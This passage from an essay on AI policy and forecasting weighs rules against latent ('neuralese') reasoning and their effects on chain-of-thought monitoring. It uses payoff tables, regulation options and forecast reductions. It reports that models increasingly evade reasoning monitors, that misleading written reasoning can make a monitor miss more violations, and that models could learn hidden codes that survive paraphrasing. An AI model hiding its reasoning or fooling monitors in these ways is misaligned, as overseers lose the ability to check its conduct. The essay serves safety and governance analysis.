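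A reply to the post argues for a commitment not to train neuralese models at all. According to the reply, by the time a company can run the sabotage tests, it has paid for the training run and wants to release the model. Its staff would argue over what counts as a fair test, and those arguments would probably favour release. Retraining with another architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably try a cheap partial fix. Sabotage tests also cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that people already know to look for, whereas written reasoning can reveal others.

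The post's author answers that a design is easier to stop once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. According to the reply, that evidence may come late, because a new architecture might make hidden reasoning improve faster without an immediate jump. Suppose a model can do 30-minute tasks without written reasoning, and that task length doubles every 12 months with the old design and every 8 months with the new one. After six months, the old design would reach 42 minutes and the new one 50, a difference too small to detect given that estimates for Astra alone ranged from 8 minutes to an hour. After three years, the old design would reach 4 hours and the new one more than 11. By then, the company might have built several generations of models on the new design.

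The architecture rule would apply sooner and requires less judgement. Another commenter notes that unbounded serial depth has a precise mathematical definition, which makes it possible to write a ban on it. The two rules could work together, as the reply suggests. They have very different implications for forecasting, since a company with excellent interpretability could adopt latent reasoning under the sabotage rule but not under the architecture rule.

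### Laws and regulators

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known bill to restrict latent reasoning and no known joint commitment by frontier developers to avoid it.

The nearest thing to a legal duty is in Europe. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the monitorability reporting requested in the 2025 paper into a filing to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. This gives the regulator information that the public may never see, but it doesn't forbid any architecture.

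Pachocki wants today's company safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars" for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He doesn't propose a bar for serial depth, and a law based on his essay might regulate monitoring results and let companies choose their architectures.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements as ways to keep models monitorable. They argue that the right choice depends on how the "monitorability tax", meaning what a developer gives up to do this, compares with the benefit to society. They want governments to prepare the means of verification now, whatever the size of the tax, because any of these mechanisms would need it.

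### When restraint holds between two developers

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year with models that reason in text. A developer that switches to latent reasoning loses $1 billion because its engineers can no longer read the model's reasoning. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also counts this loss of readability against switching. Each switch also adds $1 billion to each developer's expected losses from accidents and new regulation. Switching therefore costs the switcher $2 billion before any gain in customers. If both switch, neither gains customers and each earns $7 billion.

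The table shows one developer's annual profit in three invented cases, in billions of dollars. The other developer faces the same choice.

| Case | Both keep text | Switches alone | Keeps text alone | Both switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantage: leader gains 1, follower loses 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Costly to fall behind: leader gains 1, follower loses 4 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Large advantage: leader gains 4, follower loses 4 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

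When the advantage of latent reasoning is small, each developer gets a higher payoff from text whatever its rival does (10 instead of 9, or 8 instead of 7). The developers therefore need no agreement, and a published norm would only describe what they would do anyway.

In the middle case a developer prefers text as long as its rival keeps text, but wants to switch if the rival switches. If q is the chance that the rival has secretly switched, text is the better choice when

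10(1 − q) + 5q > 9(1 − q) + 7q

which simplifies to q < 1/3. A developer that suspects its rival more than this will switch, even though both would earn more by staying with text. Verified reports could prevent that without any penalty, simply by showing each company that the other hasn't switched. Redwood's proposal would be most valuable here.

With a large advantage, each developer earns more by switching whatever the other does, and both end up with 7 instead of 10. Knowing what the rival is doing doesn't remove the temptation. It can still help if the two companies expect to compete for several years and each would respond to a switch by switching too. Let g be the leader's gain and d the number of years before the rival catches up. Over three years, keeping the agreement earns 30 and breaking it earns

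(8 + g)d + 7(3 − d) = 21 + (1 + g)d

so breaking it pays when (1 + g)d is greater than 9. With g = 4, a company that could keep its switch to itself for two years would earn 31 and break the agreement. If a report exposed the switch after six months and the rival needed another year to train its own latent model, the lead would last 18 months. Breaking away would then earn 28.5, and the agreement would hold.

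The agreement would fail again if g rose above 5. Coverage of internal models matters because it lets the rival start sooner. If reports revealed the prototype six months before release, the lead would shrink to six months and the agreement could hold for g up to 17. A fine would work more directly. In the large-advantage case, an expected penalty of more than $2 billion a year would make reasoning in text the better choice, whether or not the rival had switched.

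Published gains from long latent reasoning are still modest, which suggests that its advantage is small for now. Looping may already offer a larger one, since OpenAI reportedly chose it. Making a model easier to monitor can also cost money even when the architecture stays the same. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so a company that serves millions of requests would have a reason to choose the stronger model.

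The table below applies the four tests. The last column assumes that a rival gains enough for switching to pay.

| Proposal | Names a threshold? | Can outsiders verify it? | Covers internal models? | Survives a large advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | No | Partly, from system cards | Training decisions, but reports only on released models | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | Doesn't specify | No |
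| OpenAI's rule on training | Yes, but not for architecture | Only with inside access | Frontier reasoning models | Doesn't restrict latent reasoning |
| Redwood Research | Gives a measure but no limit | Yes | Yes | Reporting might, but restraint might not |
| Sabotage-test rule | Yes, once developers agree on tests | Partly | Yes | Only if rivals join |
| Joint ban on long latent chains | Could use serial depth | Yes, with Redwood's reports | Yes, if it covers training | For a while, if rivals join |
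| EU code of practice | No limit on architecture | The AI Office receives reports | Mainly models sold in the EU | Reporting should, but restraint might not |
| Law with penalties | Depends on the text | Yes, with inspections | Depends on the text | Most likely to, within its jurisdiction |

### Objections to protecting written reasoning

If written reasoning will become uninformative anyway, developers who keep it would give up performance for little benefit. An OpenAI study of what drives monitorability, published in November 2026, found that better pre-training and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. GPT-6.2 Astra already evades such monitoring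 better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Written reasoning can even mislead a monitor. In a UK AISI test described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an AI monitor missed more violations when it could also read the full chain of thought.

These findings weaken the case for an architecture rule but don't defeat it. Architecture is one of the causes that OpenAI identified, and a developer can control it directly. Some of the other damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning C is informative about its output Y. For a given question, they measure this by mutual information:

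I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to approve or reject a loan, H(Y) is one bit. Reasoning that reveals the decision scores one bit, and boilerplate scores zero. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. However, text can predict an answer without revealing the model's reason for giving it, and results on test models may not carry over to a frontier model that is trying to hide something.

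OpenAI's promise not to put direct training pressure on the chain of thought would, if taken literally, rule out this repair, which is an example of the problem Korbak and colleagues foresaw with firm commitments. Schulz lists other ways to keep the text readable, such as having a second model paraphrase the reasoning before the first continues, which could disrupt hidden codes. But models can learn codes that survive paraphrasing if the training pressure is strong enough, and any of these methods might reduce performance.

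OpenAI's Joshua Achiam considers written reasoning too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. Supporters of these proposals mostly agree. The Frontier Model Forum prefers written reasoning only until interpretability can do the same job, and Delaney and colleagues want outside researchers to work on overseeing new architectures in case efforts to preserve the old ones fail. A safeguard that lasts three years is still useful if developers use that time to build a replacement. Achiam's objection is stronger against a permanent ban, or against a company that relies only on readable text for safety.

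A ban on recurrence could also block harmless designs. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out, a model with 1,000 separate layers could hide an evil plot just as well as a model that loops 100 layers ten times. The ban would stop only the looped model, and it would also stop a developer from looping a 60-layer model twice to save memory. This is a good reason to limit serial depth instead, which would allow modest looping but still exclude hundreds of latent steps.

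### How far to lower a forecast

The reductions below are judgements and apply to long latent reasoning, such as a Redwood depth of at least 100,000. Each is relative to the forecaster's existing estimate, so a 50% reduction lowers 20% to 10%.

| Commitment in force | Reduction for the developers it covers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to weigh monitorability | 0–5% | A developer can comply and still adopt |
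| Promise not to train the chain of thought | 0% | It doesn't limit architecture |
| Verified depth reports | 5–15% | They reduce suspicion between rivals but set no limit |
| Sabotage-test rule | 15–30% | Good interpretability would allow adoption |
| One developer's published depth limit | 20–40% | The company can change it if a rival pulls ahead |
| Joint depth limit with outside verification | 50–70% | No signatory has to fall behind another, but outsiders might pull ahead |
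| Law with inspections and penalties | 70–90% | Breaking it costs money, though exemptions and foreign rivals remain |

The existing recommendations and promises have been public for months, so a forecaster who has looked at how developers behaved in 2026 has already taken them into account and shouldn't lower the probability of adoption any further because of them.

A limit adopted by one company only slightly lowers the chance that at least one company will adopt latent reasoning. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of adopting it, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Halving one developer's chance lowers that to 23%, while halving all three developers' chances lowers it to 14%.

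Forecasters should weight a proposal that nobody has adopted by its chance of being adopted. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of a joint, verified limit on latent reasoning in time to matter, and expects the limit to cut the probability that developers adopt latent reasoning by 60%. The overall reduction is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, which lowers a 20% forecast to about 18%.

Disclosure rules can raise a forecast even when they make adoption less likely. In the earlier example, the question required published documentation, so a 30% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of disclosure gave a forecast of 15%. Redwood's reports might lower the chance of adoption to 27% but raise the chance of disclosure to 90%, which would raise the forecast to about 24%. A law that covered only public releases could lower the forecast, because companies might keep their latent-reasoning models for internal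 use, and then only questions that count internal use would resolve yes.

None of these reductions applies to a forecasting question that would resolve yes if a model looped twice. They also don't apply to most online weight updates, which the proposals don't address. They do apply if a model trains on its own work in the middle of a task, because Redwood's measure counts that as hidden depth.
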